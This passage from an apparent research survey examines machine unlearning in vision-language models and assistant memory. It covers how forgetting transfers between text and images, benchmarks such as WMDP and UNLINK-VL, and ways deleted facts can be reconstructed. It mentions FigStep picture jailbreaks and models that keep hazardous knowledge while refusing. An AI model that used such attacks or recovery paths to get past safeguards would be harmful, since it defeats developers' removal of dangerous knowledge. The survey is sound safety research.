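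Text unlearning can also fail to carry over to inputs with images in newer models. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 to classify memes, for instance as hateful or not, and then made them unlearn a group of memes using only the text. The language model did worse on those memes when it had only their text, but it could often classify them correctly when it also had the pictures. This task differs from refusing a harmful request because a picture provides new evidence about whether a meme is hateful.

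Their remedy prepares the model in advance, so that a few steps of text unlearning also work when pictures are present. After this preparation and unlearning, InternVL3 classified only 18% of the removed hateful-meme examples correctly when given the pictures, compared with 83% of the others. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model must usually be giving the opposite label or no usable label. If it is giving the opposite label, anyone can recover the right one by reversing the answer. Chen and colleagues' warning about models that always rank the true answer last applies here too.

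### Refusing a request and losing the knowledge

Most of these experiments measure whether a model gives a harmful answer, and the loss Balaji and colleagues used explicitly trains the model to refuse. After text unlearning, LLaVA refused nearly all FigStep requests, but its internal response to harmful pictures had hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no change.

Balaji and colleagues found the largest weight changes in the late layers, after the middle layers where, according to Venhoff and colleagues, LLaVA recognises the subject of a picture. A refusal that forms that late could respond to both pictures and words, which may help explain why refusal carries over from text to pictures in LLaVA. No one has tested this explanation directly.

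The three models in the main comparison are also old and small. Balaji and colleagues caution that larger models, or models trained on several modalities from the start, may behave differently. They tested only gradient ascent, so their results may not apply to NPO or RMU either.

To find out whether hazardous knowledge is gone, researchers need questions that test the knowledge itself. For text, the standard benchmark is WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Its creators designed it to measure hazardous knowledge and test unlearning, and introduced RMU alongside it, according to the abstract listed by MATS, a research programme. Refusals hardly affect such a test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b answered 86.3% of the biology questions correctly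 and refused 0.6%.

Balaji and colleagues wrote that no equivalent of WMDP existed for multimodal models. That still seems to be true in December 2026, although several projects come close:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virus research. Its first version had 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. In the July 2026 version, 172 of the 279 questions need images, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. The test measures what a model can do and has no forget set, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.
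- *SafeMol* (2026) covers 618 hazardous molecules, for models that work with molecular data as well as text. It tests whether a model can recognise a dangerous request about a molecule while still answering harmless ones, so it also measures refusal.
- *On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation* (2026) builds a set of synthetic pictures and questions from harmful concepts that LLaVA-1.5 itself produced. This matches the forget set to one model's knowledge, so it isn't a common standard for comparing models.
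- *From Learning to Unlearning* (2025) offers an unlearning benchmark for biomedical VLMs, but it concerns private and incorrect information.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, likewise finds that most work on the virology and immunology topics it covers uses only text, and calls the Virology Capabilities Test a notable exception. The test is also hard enough to be informative. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8%.

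Researchers could already unlearn biology from a VLM in text, check the result with WMDP and then try the virology test's image questions. But the two tests have different questions, so a gap between the scores could just mean that one is harder. A true counterpart to WMDP would test the same hazardous knowledge in text and in images, and would include a forget set for each modality so that researchers could unlearn in either one and test in the other.

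## Facts about people and places: forgetting by name tested by picture, and the reverse

It is easier to tell whether unlearning in one modality reaches the other with facts about people and places than with harmful requests. A question such as where Taylor Swift was born has one right answer, and researchers can ask it with her name or her photograph. A harmful request has many possible answers, so researchers mostly record whether the model refuses it. The results so far for facts about people and places point in the opposite direction from those for harmful requests.

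### People learned from pictures or from descriptions

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people so that no model could already know them. Each had a name, 100 training pictures and 100 written descriptions of their appearance. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to name people from either the pictures or the descriptions, then tested it on a new picture and a new description of each person.

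Facts carried over better from pictures to descriptions than from descriptions to pictures. In runs that also taught the model each person's favourite number, training on descriptions let it name everyone from a new description but only about 35% from a picture. Training on pictures let it name everyone from a new picture and 62–68% from a description. Larger models and more varied examples improved both scores but not the rate at which learning carried over. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people did improve that rate.

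Wen and colleagues found gradient ascent hard to tune and very damaging as an unlearning method, so they gave everyone a new name, continued training, and measured how far accuracy on the old names fell. Accuracy fell by similar proportions for pictures and descriptions when the retraining used the modality in which the model had first learned the names, but unevenly when it used the other modality. For example, a model that had learned people from pictures could still name most of them from pictures after retraining on descriptions.

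This suggests that unlearning works best in the modality the knowledge came from. Developers rarely know which modality that was, and web training data probably covers a famous person in both text and images. The experiment also renamed all 100 people at once, so it doesn't show whether a developer could make the model forget only some of them.

### Unlearning in both modalities at once

In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) did keep a retain set. They took 200 invented authors from a text benchmark, gave them artificial faces, and assembled 4,000 written questions and 3,770 captioned pictures. After fine-tuning a LLaVA model on both sets of data, they tried to make it forget 20 of the invented authors using only text, only pictures, or both.

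The forget score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three measures of how well the model still reproduces the right answers. It was 0.35 for the model before unlearning and 0.19 for a model that had never seen the 20 authors. Both models had a retain score of 0.51. The table gives the forget score for four methods, with the retain score in brackets.

| Method | Text only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
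| Training on "I don't know" | 0.39 (0.50) | 0.35 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.46) |
| LLMU | 0.40 (0.46) | 0.37 (0.50) | 0.33 (0.48) |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.42 (0.45) | 0.23 (0.49) | 0.28 (0.47) |
| NPO | 0.29 (0.51) | 0.24 (0.43) | 0.00 (0.00) |

LLMU combines gradient ascent, training on "I don't know" answers, and a penalty for drift. The other six methods either made the model forget very little or badly damaged what it was meant to keep.

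Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning both modalities together works better than unlearning one, which holds for the first two rows. With preference training, unlearning from pictures alone removed more of the target knowledge and did less damage to the rest, while joint NPO erased the knowledge meant to be kept as well as the knowledge meant to be forgotten. Small differences mean little here, since the paper elsewhere gives joint LLMU a forget score of 0.25 instead of 0.33. Text-only unlearning forgot the least in all four rows. Two of the three measures behind the score use pictures, so this is largely because the forgetting failed to carry over from text to pictures.

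*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains paired questions about 653 people, one with a picture and one without. Wang and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods often make a model forget a fact in one version but not the other. They also found that text unlearning worked best on the written questions and unlearning with pictures worked best on the picture questions, while a mixture improved both.

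### 250 real people, places and things

The most detailed evidence comes from UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026. It covers 250 real people, landmarks, organisations, films and other entities. The researchers kept only those that both of their model families could recognise by name and by picture. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to write 11,906 direct questions about these entities. They also wrote 20,351 questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, about 500 related entities.

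Every question and training passage has two versions, one with the subject's name and one with a picture. In the picture version, a passage about Taylor Swift becomes one about "the person in the picture", with a photograph attached. Testing uses a different photograph from training. Liu and colleagues tried gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and preference training towards false answers, each with full fine-tuning and with a small add-on module. They ran these on Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, which join pictures to text differently. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL unless stated otherwise.

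NPO with full fine-tuning removed the most. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that the model answered correctly.

| | Asked by name | Asked by picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| After unlearning with text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| After unlearning with pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Text unlearning cut accuracy from 85.1 by 35.3 points when tested by name, a 41.5% reduction, and from 82.6 by 11.6 points when tested by picture, a 14.0% reduction. Liu and colleagues call the 27.4-point difference between these percentages the transfer penalty. Unlearning with pictures reduced accuracy by 45.3% when tested by picture and 26.1% when tested by name, a penalty of 19.2 points.

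Across all eight combinations of method and fine-tuning, the penalty averaged 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 points from pictures to text, and it was smaller from pictures to text in all eight. Less than a third of the forgetting achieved with text carried over to pictures, while about three-fifths of the forgetting achieved with pictures carried over to text. In one example, a model that had unlearned Taylor Swift's birthplace by name replied that it didn't know the exact location, but it correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her photograph.

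### Forgetting or general damage

Even the 14% reduction may overstate how well text unlearning carried over to pictures, because unlearning also made the model worse at recalling facts it was meant to keep. These are the average losses across the eight runs, in percentage points.

| Unlearned with | Tested by | Loss on target facts | Loss on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Name | 25 | 11 |
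| Text | Picture | 7 | 8 |
| Pictures | Picture | 26 | 10 |
| Pictures | Name | 16 | 9 |

After the model unlearned with text, its performance on picture questions fell no more for the target facts than for neighbouring facts. The apparent weak transfer may therefore be mostly general damage. After the model unlearned with pictures, its performance on questions that used a name fell almost twice as much for the target facts as for the others, so the transfer in this direction was selective.

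Gradient ascent damaged neighbouring knowledge more than Liu and colleagues suggest when they describe that knowledge as largely preserved. With full fine-tuning on text, the method lowered accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep from 82.3% to 63.2% when tested by name. Preference training with the add-on module did the least harm but also removed little. Broader abilities held up better, though gradient ascent with the add-on module lowered the score on a set of science questions by almost six points.

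The benchmark also has 3,398 questions that require two steps, such as which state a singer's birthplace is in. Before unlearning, these were harder than the direct questions, with 69.7% right by name compared with 85.1%. After NPO with text, the order reversed, with 53.1% of the two-step questions right and 49.8% of the direct ones. Liu and colleagues take this kind of result as evidence that a model can still use a fact it no longer states. Alternatively, the second step may often have an easily guessed answer, such as a large country. The study has no model that never learned these facts, so it can't separate the two explanations. By picture, two-step accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 61.8%.

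A larger model made little difference. Liu and colleagues used only the add-on module for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. NPO with text lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 66.5% by name and from 85.9% to 78.8% by picture. The penalties were 14.0–16.2 points from text to pictures and 6.3–10.3 points from pictures to text, compared with 15.9–18.4 and 6.4–10.6 points in the corresponding runs on the smaller model.

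Venhoff and colleagues found that names and pictures use the same early layers in Qwen 2.5 VL, which suggested that an edit by name would block both. In its successor, Qwen3-VL, such an edit mostly didn't block both. Perhaps the training didn't change the facts stored in those layers and suppressed the answer somewhere else, since it could change weights throughout the language model.

The method can matter even more than the direction. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, RMU lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 88.8% to 2.5% when the subject was shown in a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when it was named. Chew and colleagues conclude that RMU cut the link between a subject's appearance and the knowledge about it, but left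 the knowledge in place. Guessing would normally score far above 2.5%, so the model may be revealing the right option by avoiding it.

Adding ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the subjects to forget to 13.9% by picture and 31.1% by name. But it also reduced accuracy on picture questions about the subjects to keep, from 86.7% to 56.7%. Each of the nine methods either caused serious damage or left substantial knowledge of the subjects to forget in at least one pathway.

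### Why harmful requests gave the opposite result

For harmful requests, text unlearning carried over better than picture unlearning. One reason might be that Balaji and colleagues trained the models to refuse, and refusal could spread from text to pictures more easily than the loss of a fact.

The refusal-training runs in UNLINK-VL test this idea directly and don't support it. With full fine-tuning on text, refusal training lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 52.9% by name but only from 82.6% to 72.6% by picture. Training on pictures lowered accuracy to 48.8% by picture and 64.3% by name. NPO showed the same asymmetry. CLEAR's results for LLMU don't support the idea either. LLMU has the same three ingredients as the loss that Balaji and colleagues used, but after text-only unlearning the forget score was 0.40, slightly higher than before.

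CLEAR also used a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, so the age and design of the models probably don't explain the conflict either. The comparison is loose, because CLEAR's training settings and scores differ from those for harmful requests, and LLMU caused little forgetting with pictures too.

Text in the "picture" training data can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both studies included it. UNLINK-VL replaces the name with a photograph, but the passage still says that the person was born in West Reading. Training on it makes those words less likely, which could help the unlearning carry over to written questions. The picture attacks that Balaji and colleagues used for unlearning also included text. The scoring can't easily explain the disagreement either, because both studies count a refusal as successful unlearning.

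The evidence fits better with a difference in what the model has to recognise. Harmful requests form a broad class, and many signs of harm, in words or in a picture, could trigger a refusal. To withhold Taylor Swift's birthplace, the model has to recognise one particular person. Training on text can tie the new response to her name, which her photograph doesn't contain.

The harmful-request tests also made transfer from text unusually easy. FigStep's pictures spell out the request in words, which is like showing a card printed with Taylor Swift's name instead of her photograph. The model's ability to read those words can't fully explain the transfer, because Chakraborty and colleagues found good transfer on attacks in which the picture supplies the harmful subject. In transfer from pictures to text, the switch from jailbreaks to plain questions may have caused some of the failure. UNLINK-VL's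 paired questions avoid this problem.

An experiment could settle the matter by using one model, one loss and paired questions for both kinds of content. Researchers would make the model unlearn a set of individuals and a set of harmful topics, each with text and with pictures. They would then test every resulting model with typed questions, photographs and pictures of the typed words, using forced choices to measure knowledge separately from refusal. The earlier difference came from the content if the two asymmetries persisted, and from the models or the data if they disappeared.

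Researchers could also test this explanation by training one copy of the model in text to refuse questions about all musicians, and another to refuse questions about 50 named ones. If breadth matters, the general refusal should carry over to photographs of musicians much better than the refusals tied to names.

### A fact never learned looks forgotten

Many benchmarks first train a model on invented facts and then try to make it forget them. If the model never learned the facts, it gives wrong answers after unlearning, and the benchmark counts those answers as evidence that the method worked.

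Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found this problem in two widely used benchmarks, FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench. Models trained on them rarely reproduced the invented people's names, jobs and other personal details exactly. Each person had only one picture and few questions, and none of the questions included the name, so the model had to learn who was in the picture and what was true of them at the same time. Kwon and colleagues built a replacement with 20 people, each with 100 pictures and 100 questions, and most of the questions include the name. After training on it, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 reproduced 91.5% of the details exactly, and 81.3% when the pictures and wording were new.

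Forgetting was harder in a larger model. After NPO, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave 21.8% of the details it was meant to forget when the question included the name, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave 36.1%. Kwon and colleagues also rank the true answer among other possible answers, on a scale from 0 (least likely) to 100 (most likely). Successful forgetting should produce a score close to 50, because a model that knew nothing would rank the true answer near the middle on average. NPO's score was about 52, yet Kwon and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model still has the knowledge.

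In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) turn the concern into a test that a benchmark must pass before anyone interprets its results. They train one model on all the data and another on the retain set alone. To pass, the model trained on all the data must score at least 15 percentage points higher than the other on the forget set, the two must score within 3 points of each other on the retain set, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set.

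With their training recipe, MLLMU-Bench failed the check. The fully trained model answered 18.9% of the forget questions and the comparison model answered 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. The threshold is a judgement, and the benchmark would pass if it were set at 12 points. But with only 100 questions, a gap that small makes it hard to tell a good method from a bad one. UMU-Bench extends MLLMU-Bench, according to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), so UMU-Bench results need the same check.

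Khan and colleagues also require evidence that the scoring and training code work. One lenient scoring rule gave an untrained model 87% for the right letters and 84% for wrong ones when the model was not shown the answer options. Two plausible coding errors prevented the model from memorising the forget set, although training finished without an error message.

Zero is also the wrong target for accuracy on the forget set. Their comparison model never trained on that set, yet it answered 77–85% of the forget-set questions on two general benchmarks, since it could work out many answers from other knowledge. An unlearned model that scores far below this has lost more than it learned from the deleted examples. Among 234 unlearned models, the strongest updates often caused this excess loss and also ruined retained knowledge.

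A score that matches the comparison model's isn't conclusive either. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues varied the order of the answer options during the initial training so that the model had to learn the content instead of memorising a letter. Of the science questions that the model got wrong in the original order after unlearning, it answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the comparison model. On the other benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%.

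### Invented facts and real ones

Invented facts make this comparison possible, but they may be unusually easy to remove. A developer who has just added a fact by fine-tuning can restore the earlier weights and lose nothing else. Chew and colleagues found that NPO removed newly taught faces and landmarks mostly within the first pass through the data, but removed real ones much more slowly.

They also prove that removing a fact from the original training must cost something, under certain assumptions. Let γ be how far the score on the target fact has to fall, and let K be the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move by at least γ/K. If moving them a distance d lowers the score on other knowledge by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, the loss is at least

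μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here μ measures how strongly any movement harms other knowledge, and ε₀ limits how much a small movement could improve it. The bound is positive when ε₀ is small enough. However, Chew and colleagues assume in the proof that movement in every direction eventually harms other knowledge, which rules out in advance a change that affects only the target. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The result explains why a trade-off might be unavoidable but doesn't establish that it is.

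UNLINK-VL avoids the problem of testing facts the models never learned, because its models answered more than 80% of the direct questions before unlearning. But retraining Qwen3-VL without data about Taylor Swift would be expensive, so the benchmark has no comparison model. The 49.8% score after unlearning could therefore include many answers that a model without those facts would have guessed. The difference between the name and picture scores is more reliable than either score alone, because both versions of a question have the same answer and guessing should help about equally with each.

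### Speech and other sound

The benchmarks described here cover only text and pictures. Unlearning research on audio has mostly had aims that don't require asking a model for the same fact in both writing and speech. The methods that Sarwar and colleagues survey make a speaker harder to identify, or stop a model from repeating memorised transcripts or generating licensed music.

An audio counterpart to UNLINK-VL would need recordings of the question read aloud, with the subject's name in it, and recordings that identify the subject without the name, such as a clip of a singer's voice. If unlearning in text is tied mainly to names, it should carry over much better to the spoken question than to the voice. A test that used only spoken questions could then make a removal look complete even though the model could still answer after hearing a few seconds of singing.

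## Deleted facts reconstructed from related facts and images that were kept

A removal can hold on every input pathway and still fail if someone can work out the deleted fact from what the developer kept. This is the simplest form of the database problem, in which the secret cell is deleted but the cells around it remain. UNLINK-VL's two-step questions gave some evidence of such a leak, but some of the correct answers may have been easy guesses. Other experiments test for this leak directly, some in a model's weights and some in the notes and photographs that an assistant stores about its user.

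### Facts that imply a deleted fact

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if it removes the target fact from a model but leaves others that logically imply it, and deep if the remaining facts no longer imply it. For example, unlearning would be superficial if it removed the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but left the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

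That example comes from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a 2025 paper that measured how much someone could infer from such leftovers. The test begins with 200 facts that a model has learned, taken from a public database of over a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, a program starts at the subject of each fact and queries the model about possible links to nearby entries in the database, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". It keeps a link if the model answers "yes" with at most one bit of entropy, then repeats the process from the entries it has reached, up to three links away. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives only the kept links and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they imply the deleted fact.

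The final score is the average fraction by which unlearning lowers this rating. A score of 1 means nobody could infer the fact any more, and 0 means unlearning had no effect. For comparison, the study also computes a direct score, for which the judge receives only the model's remaining confidence in the fact itself.

The study tested five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In all 40 runs, the score was lower when the judge saw the related facts, and in 27 of them it was more than 30% lower. Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because the direct score was already below 0.25 in 25 of the runs. For example, a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 is 74%, but the removal had already failed at 0.027. On average, the related facts lowered the score by about 0.09.

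The runs in which unlearning had a large effect are more informative. NPO with an add-on module scored 0.69 directly and 0.59 with related facts, and it changed 6% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts. Another method, SCRUB, scored 0.96 directly but only 0.66 with related facts, although it changed 85% of the neighbouring answers.

In one case, the model's uncertainty about whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits of entropy. But its confidence remained fairly high that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred from these two facts that the firm had created the building. This inference is abductive, since an architect can work for a company without designing every building it owns. Anyone could also look up who owns Brookfield Place, so this kind of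 leak matters only when the related facts are hard to find.

The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 facts. The judge sometimes found chains that the students had overlooked among 50 to 100 links, and sometimes missed chains that they had found. The study did not compare against a model that never learned the facts, so the judge might have inferred some of the same things just as easily from such a model.

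### Connected facts after unlearning

Some facts have far more neighbours than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether this affects which facts a model loses. They linked names that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and did the same for Wikipedia articles about US senators from 2000 to 2010. Each question then received a connectedness score:

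score = Σ (number of times the question mentions the name) × 0.85^(links from the name to the nearest central figure)

The sum includes every name in the question, so a question that mentions several prominent characters scores high. Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 questions per subject, before unlearning and after unlearning with each of two methods. The first, WHP, trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. The second, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on the retain set.

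| Model | Correlation between connectedness and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, presumably because they had more ways to reach them. WHP weakened this correlation, which fits the idea that it hides answers but leaves the underlying connections intact. GA+KL reversed the correlation for all four models on both subjects. Shah and colleagues argue that the best-connected facts are damaged most because they depend on weights shared with many other facts in the forget set, and each step of gradient ascent against one of those facts also damages the shared weights. Suppressing every answer evenly would weaken the correlation without reversing it.

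If this is right, gradient ascent does the most damage to the facts that are easiest to infer from others. But the correlations after GA+KL are weak, accounting for at most 6% of the variation in recall, and other results in the paper conflict with them. To test for cause and effect, Shah and colleagues reworded questions so that their scores rose or fell while their meaning stayed the same. After GA+KL, raising low scores reduced recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering high scores increased it from 37% to 62%. Both changes fit the reversal, but the starting figures conflict with it, because the high-scoring questions had almost three times the recall of the low-scoring ones before the rewording.

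The score also measures a question's wording more than the fact it asks about. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill raises the score, but it also gives the model another clue. Wording clearly affects what these unlearned models reveal, but it is still uncertain whether a fact's connections do, and in which direction.

### Photographs kept for other reasons

Wang and Zhang (*MEMLEAK*, June 2026) studied the same problem in an assistant's stored memory. They invented 113 people with 20 facts each, ten to delete and ten to keep. The facts covered location, work, preferences, relationships and possessions. For 38 of these people, an image generator produced 536 pictures, each tagged to one fact. Some pictures show their fact openly, for instance on a badge, while others only hint at it. The test used the 300 facts marked for deletion that had a visual form.

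For each fact, Wang and Zhang deleted the text and every picture tagged to it. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4, a vision-language model, the pictures kept for the same person's other facts and asked what it could infer. Three models judged by majority vote whether the answer revealed the deleted fact. The table compares this test with four others.

| What the model received | Facts recovered out of 300 | Rate |
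|---|---|---|
| The deleted fact's own pictures | 146 | 48.7% |
| Text of the same person's kept facts | 55 | 18.3% |
| Pictures kept for the same person's other facts | 36 | 12.0% |
| Pictures from unrelated people | 1 | 0.3% |
| No pictures or text | 0 | 0.0% |

One of the deleted facts was "Prefers warm tropical waters for diving". Seven pictures remained, including a tropical coast with outrigger boats, a coral reef, a diving watch and a swimmer's safety buoy. From these, the model inferred that the person strongly preferred marine environments, probably lived in or travelled to the Philippines, and regularly did water activities. All three judges counted this as a leak. None of the pictures contains the preference, and the model had to combine several of them. However, the question hinted at the answer by asking about the person's preference, and the judges accepted an answer that was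 only roughly right. The captions of the kept pictures, such as "Likes to snorkel on weekends", suggest much the same preference.

Of the 36 facts recovered from pictures, the model couldn't recover 17 (47%) from the kept text, so a developer who checked only the text would miss them. In total, the model could recover 72 of the 300 facts (24%) from at least one source: 36 from text only, 17 from pictures only and 19 from either.

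Some facts may also be recoverable only by combining text and pictures. The closest test of this used Mem0, a commercial memory system. Wang and Zhang asked Mem0 to forget each fact, then gave the model the kept pictures and the text Mem0 retrieved. The model recovered 16.3% of the facts, fewer than the 24% from the separate tests, perhaps because Mem0 retrieved only part of the text.

A model that receives no pictures can hardly answer a question about what the pictures show, so we learn little from the 0.0% in that control. The 0.3% for unrelated people's pictures is better evidence that the leaks came from the person's own material and not from lucky guesses or lenient grading.

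The result also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered 9.3% of the facts from the same pictures, but the two models had only 16 recovered facts in common, and together they recovered 16% of the facts. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones can probably infer more from the same album. Deleted facts that can't be reconstructed today may therefore be reconstructed later, just as the gap in Watson's genome could be filled once better reference data existed.

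Two people checked 100 of the judges' verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94% and with the judges on 92%, although according to the paper's checklist, the checkers were its authors. The judges were least reliable when only one of the three voted "leaked". The people agreed with the resulting verdict of "not leaked" in 37.5% of these cases, so the true leak rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

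Replacing the generated pictures with real photographs from the stock site Unsplash gave a similar rate of 10.6%. But Wang and Zhang found each photograph by searching for the text of a fact, so these albums were as tidy as the generated ones. A real album would have more irrelevant pictures and probably more unplanned clues.

### The price of deleting enough

Wang and Zhang propose deleting by content. They remove a fact's text and tagged pictures, then have a VLM examine the remaining pictures and flag any that seem related to the fact. This reduced the leaks through pictures from 36 to 6 (2.0%). Only one of the six had leaked before. Wang and Zhang call the other five marginal and attribute them to variation between the judges or to reduced noise, presumably because the model had fewer irrelevant pictures to look through.

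The remedy removed 381 of the 1,812 kept pictures (21%) across the 300 requests. That is nearly 13 pictures for each leak it prevented, mostly because it also removed pictures for facts that wouldn't have leaked. The 21% is the loss from a single request, so a user who deletes several facts could lose most of an album. The remedy does nothing about the 18.3% that leaked through text.

Complementary suppression also removes harmless information. The agency had to hide three harmless county figures to protect one, but it could calculate that hiding those three was enough. The VLM filters pictures only by whether they seem related, so it can remove harmless pictures and miss revealing ones, and nobody can prove that it has removed enough.

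In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to find which items to delete when deleting a few would be enough. They wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations and recorded every combination of other messages that implies each secret. In one case, the secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Four links together reveal this: the contract, the firm's owner, the owner's marriage and her husband's job. Two messages support each link, so deleting both messages for any link protects the secret.

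Across the 456 secrets, deleting an average of three messages beyond those that stated the secret would have been enough to prevent its recovery. Zhang and colleagues let a model choose ten messages to delete from 20 found by a search based on the deletion request. From the related messages that remained, a model could still work out 39–76% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model, compared with 85–99% when only the messages stating the secret were deleted. The main obstacle was that the search found only about half of the relevant messages. For the finance chief's wife, it found two and the model deleted both, but they supported different links and the secret remained recoverable. Searching more widely helped much more than deleting everything the first search had found.

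These rates are much higher than the 18.3% for kept text in Wang and Zhang's test because Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to follow from other messages. They show how hard it is to remove such clues when they exist, while the 18.3% better indicates how often facts about one person happen to imply each other, at least for invented people.

A memory system must also carry out the deletion itself. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 135 requests to several such systems, including some to forget conclusions the user had never stated. To fully meet a request, a system had to forget the target, resist attempts to extract it and keep unrelated memories. No system did so for more than 1.5% of the requests.

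For facts stored in a model's weights, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for chains of facts that support a target fact. Of the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain found, they unlearn the one with the lowest total model confidence. For example, the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's can together support the target that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so unlearning either one breaks that chain. The table gives the results for NPO with training on a retain set, for 100 targets from the Harry Potter books. The first column of figures runs from 0, where the supporting chains are intact, to 1, where all are broken.

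| Model | Facts unlearned | Chains broken | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.88 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |

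On Qwen, the minimal set achieves most of the protection with much less damage. On Gemma, it leaves many chains usable, and breaking nearly all of them ruins the surrounding knowledge. The method also gets worse with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Like the search through messages, the method can break only the chains it finds.

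### Whether inference counts as a leak

Wang and Zhang count it as a failure when an assistant draws a correct conclusion from pictures its user chose to keep. One could object that this is valid inference and that the assistant deleted everything it was supposed to.

Privacy researchers made a similar argument about the census. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues responded to a finding that people's race was as predictable from their names and addresses under the 2020 method as before. They compare this with medical studies showing that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can then infer that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the studies haven't violated his privacy. To say otherwise, they write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential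 Privacy* (2022) likewise objects to comparing what people know before and after a data release, because that counts everything they learn as a violation.

In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang argue that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose private information, and that differential privacy simply assumes such inference is not a violation.

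Wang and Zhang reply that an answer counts as a leak only if the user has asked the assistant to forget the fact, the answer reveals it, and the evidence comes from the same user's stored data. Under this definition, a model that uses a user's stored photographs to reconstruct a fact the user deleted has leaked it, whereas recognising Paris from any photograph of the Eiffel Tower is a general ability.

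This is compatible with the argument about smoking. It is general knowledge that diving watches often belong to divers, like the link between smoking and cancer. But the assistant has also kept personal evidence about the diver. Differential privacy, as the census uses it, compares results with and without everything a person contributed, and the test with unrelated people's pictures suggests that the inference fails without any of the diver's pictures.

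The result changes if the comparison leaves out only the deleted fact. If the diver had never mentioned that preference, the other seven pictures would still be there and the model would draw the same conclusion. By that standard, the 12% isn't a leak, and a model retrained without the deleted record could still show it. The right standard depends on the purpose of the request. Someone correcting an outdated preference may only want the assistant to stop using it, while someone hiding an illness wants nobody to work it out. In the second case, the assistant could show the user which pictures suggest the illness and ask whether to delete them.

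### From personal facts to hazardous skills

None of these experiments used hazardous knowledge, and Wang and Zhang's definition of a leak doesn't carry over to it. Their definition excludes general inference, which is the main worry with hazardous knowledge because a model could infer it from ordinary science that belongs to no particular user. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that a developer retraining a model can leave out a specific paper on designing viruses, but not a general pattern such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", which the model may learn from many different sources.

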